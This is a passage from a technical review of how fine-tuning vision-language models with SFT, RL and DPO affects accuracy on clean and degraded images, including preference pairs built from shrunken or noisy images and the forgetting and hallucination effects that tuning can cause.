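Research on image encoders offers better support for the mechanism. According to Erol, Geirhos and colleagues found that vision models that favour texture over shape are especially sensitive to blur, which removes fine detail. Tu and colleagues tested 84 versions of CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and found that fine-tuning can reduce a helpful preference for shape. These models don't write answers, so the results show only that a shift away from shape can happen in the part of a VLM that processes the image.

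VLMs can learn to use finer detail. In *Same or Not?*, Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025) built 561,000 questions about whether two similar pictures show the same object, such as two vacuum cleaners of one brand with different handles. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B on these questions with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model samples responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Its average accuracy on six sets of fine-grained questions rose from 53.0 to 67.0 percent, and most scores on general benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly. The researchers did not test degraded images, so it is unknown whether the training makes the model less accurate on them. Blurring the test images would be a good way to find out.

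One can test for this cause by comparing the tuned and untuned models at several levels of degradation. In the toy case, the tuned model stays ahead until degradation lowers the accuracy of the digits below 80 percent, and then falls behind. Huang and colleagues report scores at only two image sizes, so we can't tell from their scores where the tuned model might fall behind.

A more direct test uses images in which the digits and the shading conflict, such as sales tables where the lighter row sold more. The mechanism is present if fine-tuning makes the model follow the digits more often on clean copies, and the model still tries to read them on shrunken copies instead of using the shading.

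### Forgetting and changes in how the model answers

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can lower accuracy on them, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. It can also change the form of the answers. The model may stop writing out its working, hit the length limit, or answer in words that the scoring rule does not recognise. None of this depends on image quality, so it should lower clean and degraded scores by similar amounts, and *D* should be near zero. The losses should be largest on tasks that differ most from the training data.

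This explanation fits the measured losses better than reliance on detail does. For example, after SFT on photographs, the 7B model lost about as much on clean mathematics problems as on shrunken ones.

In *Lost in Read-out* (November 2026), Li, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models to rate photograph quality, then tested them on LLVisionQA, a set of questions about what the model perceives in an image. Every model trained without a constraint lost 4 to 44 percentage points of accuracy. The models in which training had updated all the weights answered none of 40 simple factual questions. They wrote sentences about image quality instead, and one publicly released model produced "the capital of the image is good".

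The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its answers to generic questions and those of the untuned model. It rated photographs as well as before and gained 2.9 to 3.2 points on LLVisionQA. This version used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Stopping LoRA training early also avoided the damage, so the model could learn the new task without it. Training on quality ratings is unusually narrow because nearly every target has the same form, so fine-tuning on varied questions and full responses should do less harm.

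### Earlier explanations of forgetting

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared two ways of adapting an image model to a new classification task. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while linear probing trains only a new final layer. On average across ten datasets, full fine-tuning scored higher than linear probing on images like those in training (85 percent against 83), but lower on images from a different distribution (59 percent against 66).

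Their theory uses a simple network whose output is *v*<sup>⊤</sup>*Bx*, where the matrix *B* turns the input *x* into features and the vector *v* is the final layer. With training inputs *X*, targets *Y* and squared error, the gradient for *B* is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

For any direction *u* at right angles to all the training inputs, *Xu* is zero, so training doesn't change the features *Bu*. It changes the features in the other directions and adjusts *v* to fit them. The adjusted *v* no longer fits the unchanged features *Bu*, so the output for inputs in that direction becomes wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

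The result applies only loosely to VLMs. The 7-point loss was measured against linear probing, so it does not show that the model fell below an untuned one. The theory also assumes a new final layer that has not learned the task, whereas a VLM keeps its existing output layer. When Kumar and colleagues trained the final layer first and then fine-tuned the whole model, the features changed 10 to 100 times less than with plain fine-tuning, and accuracy on the shifted images was 10 points higher.

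Feature distortion could still harm performance more on degraded images than on clean ones, if blur produces inputs in directions that clean training images lack. A negative *D* alone therefore doesn't prove that the model relies on fine detail.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT with RL by training an 11-billion-parameter Llama VLM on two tasks and then testing it under changed rules. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four pictured cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. The other task was street navigation, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

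| Task with images, new rule | Starting accuracy | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

A model that keeps counting a king as 10, or giving compass directions, will fail these tests however accurately it reads the images. These losses probably come more from fixed answering habits than from worse vision. Chu and colleagues also changed the images' appearance, replacing black card suits with red ones and using different cities, and report that SFT models did poorly there too. These changes are closer to a change in image quality, though neither removes detail.

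SFT also lowers scores on other visual tasks. *ViSurf* (2025) reports that a VLM fine-tuned without question-answering data did worse on questions about charts and documents, while the paper's method, which combines SFT with RL, avoided this loss. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), models that learned a sequence of visual tasks forgot less with RL than with SFT, but still forgot a noticeable amount. The training data may account for part of the gap between SFT and RL, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to narrow it by filtering the SFT examples.

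### Forgetting when the model trains on its own responses

Many of these comparisons trained the model on answers that it had not written. Correct-answer fine-tuning with rejection sampling ought to be gentler. Let *p*(*y*) be the untuned model's probability of giving response *y* to a question. Rejection sampling removes the wrong responses and scales up the rest:

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{P(\text{correct})}\ \text{ for correct } y, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -\ln P(\text{correct})$$

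Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that no other distribution of only correct responses is closer to *p* by this measure. If the model answers the sales-table question correctly in 70 percent of samples, the divergence is only 0.36. The divergence is far larger if the responses come from another author and the model would almost never write them.

A fine-tuned model seems to forget less when it stays closer to the untuned model. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with many training settings. The KL divergence between the untuned and tuned models on the new task predicted how much performance the tuned models lost on older benchmarks (R² = 0.71).

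In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the R² was 0.96, compared with at most 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. The network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different solutions were equally accurate. SFT on the solution closest to the original network caused even less forgetting than RL, so the outputs the model learned mattered more than the algorithm used to train it.

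The experiments also tested whether RL forgets less than SFT because it learns from wrong responses or because it samples new responses during training. One method trained only on correct answers but kept sampling new responses as the model changed, and it retained old skills about as well as full RL. Another method used correct and wrong responses collected in advance from outside the model, and it forgot about as much as SFT. So in these experiments, the model kept its old skills because it trained on newly sampled responses, not because it learned from wrong answers.

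The closest test of Huang and colleagues' SFT recipe used text-only models. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses per question from the untuned model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. The table shows Qwen-2.5-1.5B's average drop in score, in percentage points, on tasks other than the one used for training. The training tasks were following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown).

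| Training method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on its own correct responses | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| SFT on a 70B model's correct responses | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| RL | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

So training a model on its own responses does not reliably protect it, probably because training goes past the gentle target described above. Once the weights have changed, the stored responses are no longer what the model would write, yet each further pass makes the same few responses more probable. When Chen and colleagues sampled new responses at the start of every pass, most of the forgetting disappeared and the model still learned the task. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model learned less.

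Their results weaken the claim that KL divergence explains forgetting. Across all their models and methods, its correlation with the drop in performance was only 0.52. On MMLU, training on the 1.5B model's own responses gave a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while training on the larger model's responses gave a divergence of 9.2 and a drop of 11.9 points. A large divergence is still a useful warning of forgetting, but a model can forget a lot even when the divergence is small.

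These findings make forgetting a credible explanation for what Huang and colleagues saw, since losses of several points are well within the range found. The size of the losses may not carry over, because the 1.5B model has no image encoder and was trained at 20 times the learning rate that Chen and colleagues used for 7B models. The findings don't explain why DPO did better than SFT, because DPO also used responses collected once from the untuned model and so had no advantage from fresh sampling.

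Training on a particular style can also cause forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier that can express each right answer in several ways. When training favours one wording, it can also move the boundary between right and wrong answers, even if every training example is correct. Training a model on its own responses introduces little new style, but filtering them for correctness can still favour some styles over others. For instance, if the correct responses tend to be short, SFT will make the model's responses shorter.

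Changes in response format can also raise a score. Huang and colleagues found that the untuned model writes longer responses when images are degraded. If some of its responses to shrunken WikiTQ tables were cut off or never reached a definite answer, any fine-tuning that taught it to finish with an answer would raise its score. That could be why all nine tuned models scored higher on those tables, but confirming this would require reading the responses.

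The easiest check is to read a sample of responses and count how many are cut off, how many contain no answer that the scoring rule can extract, and how many a person would mark correct although the rule did not. Repeating the test with an explicit instruction about the answer format shows how much of the loss is easy to reverse. The most useful questions for detecting forgetting have no pictures, such as a mathematics problem with its diagram described in words. If the tuned model has become worse at those too, vision can't be the whole explanation.

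### Answers that contain more than the model can see

A training response can be correct and still include details that the model can't recover from the image. Suppose the model's image tokens don't distinguish 48 from 43, and both numbers are equally common in the training tables. The best the model can do is assign each a probability of one half. It learns to output a specific number, which is wrong half the time. It doesn't learn to report that the number is illegible, because no target response includes such a report.

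If this is the cause, the tuned model should invent more details than the untuned one, even on clean images. The problem should grow with the amount of training data and with how much more the writer of the responses could see in the images than the model can. It may be worse on degraded images, where the model has to guess more.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older VLM. They had a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, write detailed image descriptions, then fine-tuned LLaVA on 2,500 to 10,000 of these descriptions. Their main test was POPE, in which a model answers whether particular objects are present in a picture. The stronger model's F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, was 88.91. LLaVA's was 85.87 before fine-tuning, fell after fine-tuning on even the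 smallest set, and fell further as the set grew. Two measures of invented content on another benchmark, AMBER, also got worse.

This explanation would account for the decline with more data, but so would forgetting. The stronger model's descriptions probably differ from LLaVA's in length, style, and visual detail, and POPE requires yes-or-no answers rather than descriptions. The experiment has no comparison model trained on LLaVA's own descriptions of the same images, which would have shown how much of the loss came from details LLaVA couldn't detect.

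A second experiment supports part of the mechanism. Untuned LLaVA described 500 photographs, and 49.0 percent of the descriptions mentioned an object that was not there. The researchers then asked the model about each of these objects separately and removed those it classified as absent, which lowered the figure to 36.0 percent. So LLaVA's free-form descriptions include some objects that it correctly classifies as absent when asked about them directly.

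Marsili and colleagues ran a larger test, again with clean images. They collected Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations for 136,000 of their image pairs, keeping only those with a correct final answer, and used them for SFT on Qwen2.5-VL 3B. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same pairs with RL, which rewarded only the final answer.

| Test set | Untuned | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
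| Household objects, as in training | 50.1% | 61.2% | 64.0% |
| Retail products | 43.5% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Landmarks | 53.9% | 47.6% | 48.5% |
| Art | 55.5% | 52.3% | 58.7% |
| Birds | 60.7% | 53.9% | 65.0% |
| Animals and plants | 54.4% | 54.2% | 58.7% |

SFT lowered the model's score on four of the six sets, although one of those losses was only 0.2 points, and RL lowered it on one. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone can therefore make a VLM worse even when no images are degraded. Gemini may have described details that the smaller model could not see, but the SFT model also had to learn another model's way of writing, so forgetting is an equally good explanation for the losses.

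The mismatch should be much smaller in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, because the same model wrote the responses while looking at the same clean images, except where it guessed correctly. If a model can see the answer to 40 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, it gets 70 percent right, and 43 percent of the responses that pass the filter are guesses. Far fewer guesses pass when the questions have open answers, such as the difference between two sales figures.

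Researchers can test for this cause by fine-tuning three copies of the model on the same images with different responses. The first copy trains on the stronger model's responses, and the second trains on the untuned model's own responses. The third trains on the stronger model's responses with every detail removed that the untuned model fails to confirm when asked directly. If accuracy falls because of details the model can't see, the third copy should keep most of its accuracy. The responses should be similar in length and style across the three sets, or the comparison will have the same weakness as the LLaVA experiment.

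### Damaged visual information, or information the model fails to use

Fine-tuning may also make a model answer badly by changing how it represents images or how it uses those representations. Each layer of a VLM turns the image tokens into new vectors, and the last layers turn the result into words, a step called the read-out here. Training could damage the vectors so that they no longer separate 48 from 43. It could also leave that information intact but change the read-out so that it uses the information badly.

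A model may misread an image because its internal vectors lack the needed information or because it doesn't use information they contain. Either problem could affect degraded images more than clean ones, and accuracy alone can't distinguish them. Researchers therefore use linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors while the model stays fixed. If a probe can tell 48 from 43 but the model confuses them in its answers, the information is present but the model isn't using it.

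Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, averaged the image vectors at each layer of several VLMs and trained probes on them to recognise bird species and other classes. Probes trained on the language model's middle layers did clearly worse than probes trained on the vectors that enter it. Vectors from different objects in a picture also became more alike. The researchers added a training loss that makes the middle layers predict the original image vectors, and they report that it improves results on vision-language tasks.

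A drop in probe accuracy doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. When they followed one model through its original training, its probe accuracy fell while its accuracy on GQA rose. The middle layers may rearrange visual information into a form that suits language but is harder for a simple classifier to use. The finding also concerns the training that first produces a VLM, so it doesn't show that later SFT causes further damage. Fine-tuning can even raise probe accuracy. After Marsili and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL with RL, a probe on its image encoder recognised breeds of cats and dogs 79.1 percent of the time, up from 75.0.

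The read-out can lose information even in an untuned model. Li and colleagues used probes to estimate the quality of photographs from the internal representations of five VLMs. Ratings from probes on the image encoder had a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.92 with human ratings, and ratings from probes on the last language layer had one of 0.84 to 0.91. The models' own answers reached only 0.54 to 0.80. Most of the loss therefore occurred in the final step, where the model chooses between "good" and "poor". Probing would also work for reading digits, although that is a different skill from judging quality.

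For degraded images, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, tried to repair the vectors and the read-out separately. They connected one fixed image encoder to four language models through a trained connector, which served as the read-out. A recovery module tried to turn the vectors of a corrupted image back into those of the clean one. They then tested each combination of original or recovered vectors with a connector trained only on clean images or one trained further on clean and corrupted images. With LLaVA-1.5 as the language model, the GQA scores under corruption were:

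| Vectors | Connector trained on clean images | Connector trained further on clean and corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.99 | 59.74 |
| Recovered | 58.82 | 59.67 |

Across four models and nine benchmarks, further training of the connector raised the score for recovered vectors in 33 of 36 cases. When both connectors had this training, the recovered vectors scored higher than the original ones in only 10 of 36 cases, so recovering the vectors did not help. These counts include very small differences.

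When the connector for recovered vectors received the same amount of further training on clean images alone, the score rose from 58.82 to 59.35, more than half of the full gain. Further training on clean images therefore doesn't have to make a model worse on corrupted ones. But this training changed only the connector, which learned to reproduce the original VLM's image tokens, whereas SFT trains a model to write answers.

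The experiment is weaker evidence about damaged vectors. On a sample of GQA images, the recovery module did not bring the vectors closer to the clean ones, so it is not surprising that it did not raise the GQA score. The rebuilt models were also very poor at reading, scoring only about 7 to 12 on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. The results therefore may not apply to tables.

The simplest way to locate the cause of the drop in performance in a model tuned with SFT is to swap parts with the untuned model. The tester combines the tuned encoder and connector with the untuned language model, and the untuned encoder and connector with the tuned language model, then runs both combinations on clean and degraded images. If the drop appears with the tuned encoder and connector, fine-tuning has changed how the model converts images into tokens. If it appears with the tuned language model,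 probes on that model's layers can show whether the digits are still recoverable there. If the encoder and connector were frozen during training, they cannot be the cause and the swap is unnecessary.

Probes need a control because a classifier with enough labels can find patterns in almost any vectors. Li and colleagues probed an encoder with random weights and still got a correlation of 0.56. For the sales tables, the tester should train separate probes for the tuned and untuned models at each image quality, and score them on tables the probes have not seen. If probe accuracy fell only in the tuned model, and mainly on degraded images, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning had damaged the model's visual information.

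## How to build preference pairs from clean and degraded images

Huang and colleagues build each preference pair from the untuned model's own responses, in four steps:

1. They copy the training image and shrink each side to 10 percent of its length.
2. They give the untuned model the question with the clean image and sample one response, including the reasoning. They then ask the same question with the degraded copy.
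3. They mark the clean-image response as preferred and the degraded-image response as rejected.
4. For label-free training, they keep every pair. For label-based training, they check both final answers against the answer key and keep a pair only if the clean-image response is correct and the degraded-image response is wrong.

DPO then compares the two responses, with the clean image as the conditioning image for both.

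Building label-free pairs requires two responses per question, but no answer key, human judge or second model. The label-based version needs the answer key and discards most of the data. On HiTab, it keeps 2,841 of the 7,417 training questions, or 38.3 percent. The 2,841 may be an estimate rather than a count, since applying the HiTab test set's share, also 38.3 percent, to the training set gives the same number. If SFT also drew one response per question, it would keep about 67 percent of the questions, so the three methods probably train on different amounts of data.

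### What each pair teaches

The label-free rule assumes that the response to the clean image is better. Huang and colleagues report the counts needed to check this assumption on the 1,584 HiTab test questions, using the 7B model and tables shrunk to 10 percent.

| Clean-image response | Degraded-image response | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 607 | 38.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 73 | 4.6% |
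| Right | Right | 456 | 28.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 448 | 28.3% |

Exactly one response is right for 680 questions, and the rule picks it in 607 of them (89 percent). For the other 904 questions (57 percent of the total), both responses are right or both are wrong, so the final answers give no reason to prefer either. A training set built without labels includes these pairs too, so the 89 percent figure understates its noise.

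The 73 reversed cases do direct harm because they make DPO favour a wrong answer over a right one. If the training questions contain the same proportion of reversed cases, label-free training on HiTab includes about 340 such pairs. Huang and colleagues attribute these cases to lucky guesses or noise, which is plausible when each image gets only one sampled response.

What the model learns from the remaining pairs depends on where the two responses diverge. The DPO loss conditions both responses on the same question and image, so any words they share at the start have the same probability and cancel out. In the pair "48 minus 31 is 17" and "43 minus 31 is 12", the responses first differ at the misread number, which is what the model should learn from. But if both responses read the sales table correctly and reach 17, one in a single line and the other after a paragraph of checking, DPO still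 pushes their probabilities apart and the model learns a preference about style.

A pair may still be useful when both responses are wrong. "48 minus 31 is 18" has an arithmetic error but uses the correct values from the table, so it should rank above "43 minus 31 is 12", which uses a misread value. If the model uses the wrong year with both images, the pair only ranks one mistake above another. Huang and colleagues write that pairs with two wrong answers provide no useful information, although their method relies on the idea that comparing imperfect responses can show a direction of improvement. They did not train on each group of pairs separately, so their results don't show which view is right.

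Label-based training gained an average of 1.4 points more than label-free training across the nine clean-image comparisons above, even though it used only 38 percent as many pairs on HiTab. Most of the discarded pairs were apparently not needed.

### Three earlier methods

In 2024, two years before *VisualDeltas*, three groups working with versions of LLaVA used responses to damaged images as the rejected responses. They disagreed about where the preferred responses should come from.

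Zhou and colleagues thought that a pair might not teach a model how text relates to an image if both responses were wrong, so their method, POVID, uses the dataset's own answer as the preferred response. GPT-4V, a stronger model, creates some of the rejected responses by inserting plausible errors into the correct answer, such as a fishing pole that isn't in the picture. Others come from the model being trained, which makes its own errors when it is given the image with diffusion noise (random noise added in many small steps).

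POVID generates these noisy-image responses by having the model predict each token from the noisy image and the preceding tokens of the preferred response. If the preferred response is "48 minus 31 is 17" and the noise makes the model misread the first number, the rejected response might be "43 minus 31 is 17". The two responses have the same length and differ only where the noise changed a prediction.

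Zhou and colleagues mainly measured hallucination. Before training, 66.8 percent of LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned an object that was not in the picture. Training with noisy images alone reduced this to 50.4 percent, with GPT-4V's edits alone to 39.6 percent, and with both to 31.8 percent. They write that image distortion improved every benchmark, but in their own results, scores fell slightly with distortion alone on two of them, including POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects (85.90 to 85.19).

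In *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs without needing correct answers. Their method, SeVa, uses the model's response to the original image as the preferred response and its response to an altered copy as the rejected one. This is nearly the same as label-free *VisualDeltas*. They used about 16,000 questions, mostly about text in pictures and book covers, and altered the images mainly with diffusion noise. They tested LLaVA-1.5 on nine benchmarks with ordinary images.

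SeVa's gains were large on tests where GPT-4 grades free-form answers. The 7B model rose from 30.5 to 37.2 on MM-Vet and from 63.4 to 72.2 on LLaVA-Bench. On tests with fixed answers, the changes were much smaller. Scores rose by 1.3 points on MMBench and 0.8 on POPE, and fell by 1.3 on GQA. The trained model also wrote longer answers, which may have raised its scores from GPT-4. SeVa is therefore good evidence that such pairs can change how a model answers, but weaker evidence that they improve its visual perception.

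*Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces STIC, a method that trains a model on descriptions of 6,000 unlabelled photographs. The preferred descriptions come from a long prompt that leads the model through subjects, setting, mood and colours. Half of the rejected descriptions come from prompts that invite the model to imagine extra objects, and the other half come from an ordinary prompt with a low-resolution or colour-distorted image. A second stage fine-tunes the model on 5,000 ordinary training examples, with its own image descriptions added to the prompts.

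Over seven benchmarks, STIC raised LLaVA-1.6's average from 54.7 to 58.7 percent. Deng and colleagues also tried the first stage without rejected responses, training only on the preferred descriptions:

| Training | ScienceQA | TextVQA | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 60.3 | 77.3 |
| Preferred descriptions only | 71.8 | 63.7 | 76.7 |
| Full STIC | 75.3 | 65.2 | 79.2 |

The rejected responses clearly helped, but these scores can't show how much of the gain came from degrading the images, because STIC changes the prompt as well as the image, and half of the rejected responses involve no damaged image.

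### How strong the degradation should be

Huang and colleagues repeated label-free training with copies shrunk to 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the original side length, then tested the models on clean images. The table gives the change from the untuned model in percentage points, averaged over the five test sets.

| Size of degraded copy | 7B, trained on HiTab | 7B, VQA v2 | 7B, GQA | 3B, HiTab | 3B, VQA v2 | 3B, GQA |
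|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.3 | +5.4 | +4.8 | +4.4 |
| 20% | +1.4 | +1.4 | +1.5 | +3.5 | +4.1 | +3.8 |
| 40% | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +3.1 | +4.1 | +3.4 |
| 60% | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 | +2.5 | +4.3 | +2.1 |
| 80% | −0.7 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +2.4 | +4.0 | +2.5 |

The strongest degradation gives the best average in every column and is best, or tied for best, in 25 of the 30 combinations of model, training set and test set.

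Preference training with mildly degraded images can make the 7B model worse. After training on VQA v2 with copies at 80 percent, the model scored 58.00 percent on clean WikiTQ tables, against 66.40 for the untuned model. This 8.4-point loss is larger than any SFT caused on clean images in the main comparison. DPO alone therefore does not protect a model from losses on other datasets, and the pairs have to contain a real difference in quality.

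The HiTab test counts show why mild degradation fails. The number of questions the model gets right only with the clean image, minus the number it gets right only with the degraded one, equals the difference in total correct answers. This difference favours the clean image by 1,063 − 529 = 534 questions at 10 percent, 168 at 20 percent and only 8 at 40 percent. If exactly one response were right for 200 questions at 40 percent, a rule that always prefers the clean-image response would be right 104 times and wrong 96 times. At 60 and 80 percent, the model gets 14 more questions right with the smaller image, so the rule does no better than chance.

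The 3B model's gains are harder to explain. It gained 2.4 to 4.0 points even with copies at 80 percent of full size, although before tuning it was slightly more accurate on HiTab at that size than at full size. Most of the gain came from WikiTQ, where the score rose by 8 to 14 points. SFT produced similar gains on that dataset, so the 3B model probably learned something there that has little to do with image quality, such as giving its answer in the expected form.

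Huang and colleagues' experiments don't show the "inverted-U trend" they describe, in which very severe degradation also harms training because both responses become unreliable. They call 10 and 20 percent moderate, but 10 percent was the most severe setting they tried, and the averages were still rising there. A fair test would include more severe degradation, such as 5 percent, where the sales table would fill only four image tokens, or a blank image.

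There is evidence from other models that the benefit of adding noise peaks and then falls. In SeVa's experiments, pairs made with weak diffusion noise raised LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score to 37.2, while pairs made with strong noise raised it only to 34.6. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the most useful rejected responses are wrong but believable. Too much noise can produce responses that aren't believable. When Zhou and colleagues added enough noise to a picture of a table setting, the model's most likely next word after "knife and" became "pixel". Teaching a model to avoid such a response does little to improve how it reads clear pictures.

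The best size depends on the images. A table with large print may need more shrinking than one with small print before the model misreads it. One way to choose that takes little compute is to run the untuned model on a few hundred labelled questions at several sizes and count, at each size, how often it is right only on the clean image and how often only on the degraded one.

### Other degradations and pairs from other models

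Huang and colleagues also made pairs with Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount, and with motion blur. They trained the 7B model on HiTab and again tested on clean images.

| Degradation used for the pairs | HiTab | WikiTQ | VQA v2 | GQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 67.93 | 66.40 | 60.00 | 39.95 | 24.87 |
| Shrinking to 10%, label-free | 71.91 | 67.15 | 62.65 | 42.05 | 25.16 |
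| Gaussian noise | 72.22 | 67.55 | 63.10 | 43.85 | 25.23 |
| Motion blur | 72.22 | 68.60 | 64.00 | 42.15 | 24.54 |

Noise did slightly better than shrinking on all five test sets, and blur did so on four, but the differences are within sampling error. Pairs can therefore be useful without the loss of image tokens that shrinking causes, so the method should also suit VLMs that resize every image to a fixed size. The researchers prefer shrinking because it takes little compute, gives the same result every time and needs little tuning. They don't state how strong the noise or blur was. They also didn't test on noisy or blurred images, so it is unknown whether pairs made with one degradation help most against that same degradation.

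The two responses in a pair can also differ in quality because different models wrote them. Huang and colleagues trained the 7B model on two kinds of pairs. In the first, a 32B model wrote the preferred response and the 7B model wrote the rejected one. In the second, the 7B model wrote the preferred response and a 3B model wrote the rejected one. They again used HiTab as the training set.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Change on WikiTQ | Change on MathVision |
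|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model | 7B model | +4.15 | −2.99 |
| 7B model | 3B model | +0.85 | −2.21 |
| 7B model, clean image | 7B model, degraded image (label-free) | +0.75 | +0.29 |
| 7B model, clean image | 7B model, degraded image (label-based) | +3.50 | +0.26 |

On HiTab itself, the model trained on the 32B model's responses scored 67.55 percent, slightly below the untuned model and 4.36 points below the label-free one. The second gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real. The larger model's 0.65-point advantage over label-based training on WikiTQ could easily be due to chance.

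The comparison with the 3B model is more informative because the 7B model wrote the preferred responses in both that experiment and label-free training, so the main difference was in the rejected ones. WikiTQ scores were almost the same, but MathVision scores fell by about two standard errors when the rejected responses came from the 3B model and held steady when they came from degraded images. One possible reason is that the two models differ in writing style as well as accuracy, so the 7B model may have learned to avoid the 3B model's style, which it would seldom have used anyway.

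Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, give a mathematical argument for using a model's own responses. They argue that if the reference model is very unlikely to write the preferred response, the ratio π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub> becomes huge, so the pair is treated as already learned and its weight in training drops to zero. This can't be true at the start, when every pair has a weight of one half. The argument is stronger later in training, because even a tiny rise in the probability of a very unlikely response is large relative to the reference.

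### Longer responses to degraded images

Pairs made from degraded images can differ in length as well as accuracy. On HiTab, Huang and colleagues found that the 7B model writes longer responses when the table is shrunken, especially for questions it gets right only with the clean image. They call this "compensatory inefficiency", meaning that the model produces more reasoning to make up for an unclear picture but still gets the answer wrong. With the shrunken sales table, it might note that the North's figure could be 43 or 48, check the column headings twice and settle on 43.

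If most rejected responses are longer than the chosen ones, the model can lower the DPO loss by writing shorter responses. Suppose a rejected response contains 100 extra tokens of checking, and training lowers the log-probability of each by 0.04. The response's log-probability then falls by 4. With β at 0.1, the loss improves as much as in the first worked example, though the model may be no better at telling 48 from 43.

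The model can learn this from nearly every pair, whereas each misread number appears in only a few. After DPO, the model's responses to clean images did become shorter, by both mean and median, while its accuracy rose. These results don't show how much of the accuracy gain came from better reading.

Shorter responses could themselves improve accuracy, because fewer would hit a length limit before reaching an answer. Long reasoning can also make a model rely less on the image. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that VLMs' accuracy rose at first as they reasoned for longer, then levelled off and could then fall. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that models attend less to image tokens, and more to the instructions, as their reasoning grows. If the same happens on HiTab, a model that learns to respond briefly may also use the table better.

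However, shorter responses aren't always better, and poor visual input doesn't always produce longer ones. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models reasoned more briefly and did worse when a question's text appeared as an image instead of as ordinary text. Training them to restore the long reasoning recovered accuracy. In STIC's published examples, the descriptions of low-resolution photographs are shorter than the preferred ones, and training on pairs like these would teach a model to write more. Anyone who builds pairs should therefore measure the lengths of both responses before training, separately for each of the four outcome groups.

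### Filtering the pairs

SeVa uses the simplest filter: it drops pairs whose two responses are identical, which removed about half of the original 16,000. These pairs produce zero gradient because the two terms in the DPO loss cancel, so removing them saves computation and frees space in each training batch.

Responses that differ in wording but agree in substance are more troublesome, because their gradient is not zero. For questions with short answers, one can drop every pair whose final answers match, without using an answer key. On the HiTab test set, this would remove all 456 pairs in which both responses are right, except any whose answers are formatted differently, and some in which both are wrong. The share of pairs with a right preferred answer and a wrong rejected one would rise from 38 percent to at least 54 percent. The 73 reversed pairs would remain. Huang and colleagues did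 not try this filter, which would fall between their label-free and label-based versions.

To control for length, a builder can sample several responses to each image and choose a preferred and a rejected one of similar length. If that leaves too few pairs, a looser rule is to make the preferred response the longer one in about half of the pairs, so that length doesn't predict which response is preferred. This balance should hold within each outcome group, because pairs with two right answers could otherwise still teach the model to be brief. POVID avoids the problem by predicting each token of the rejected response from the preceding tokens of the preferred one, so both have the same length. However, the model might never write such a response from start to finish.

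Zhang and colleagues keep a pair only if both responses are fluent, judged by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns the text a high probability. They also require the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses to fall within a set range. This can remove some pairs with very unequal lengths, because each extra token usually lowers a response's log-probability. But it controls length only indirectly, since a long, predictable response can have the same total log-probability as a short, surprising one.

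Zhang and colleagues' method makes some pairs from clean images and copies with Gaussian noise, and others by zooming in on a relevant part of the image or erasing it. Training with the noise pairs but without the zoom pairs raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 score on POPE from 85.10 to 85.84, while the full method raised it to 87.42. On images with moderate noise, the full method's lead over the untuned model grew to more than 4 points. About 2 of those points are specific to degradation, as measured by *D*. However, the model also saw noisy images during training, so the pairs may not explain all of the improvement.

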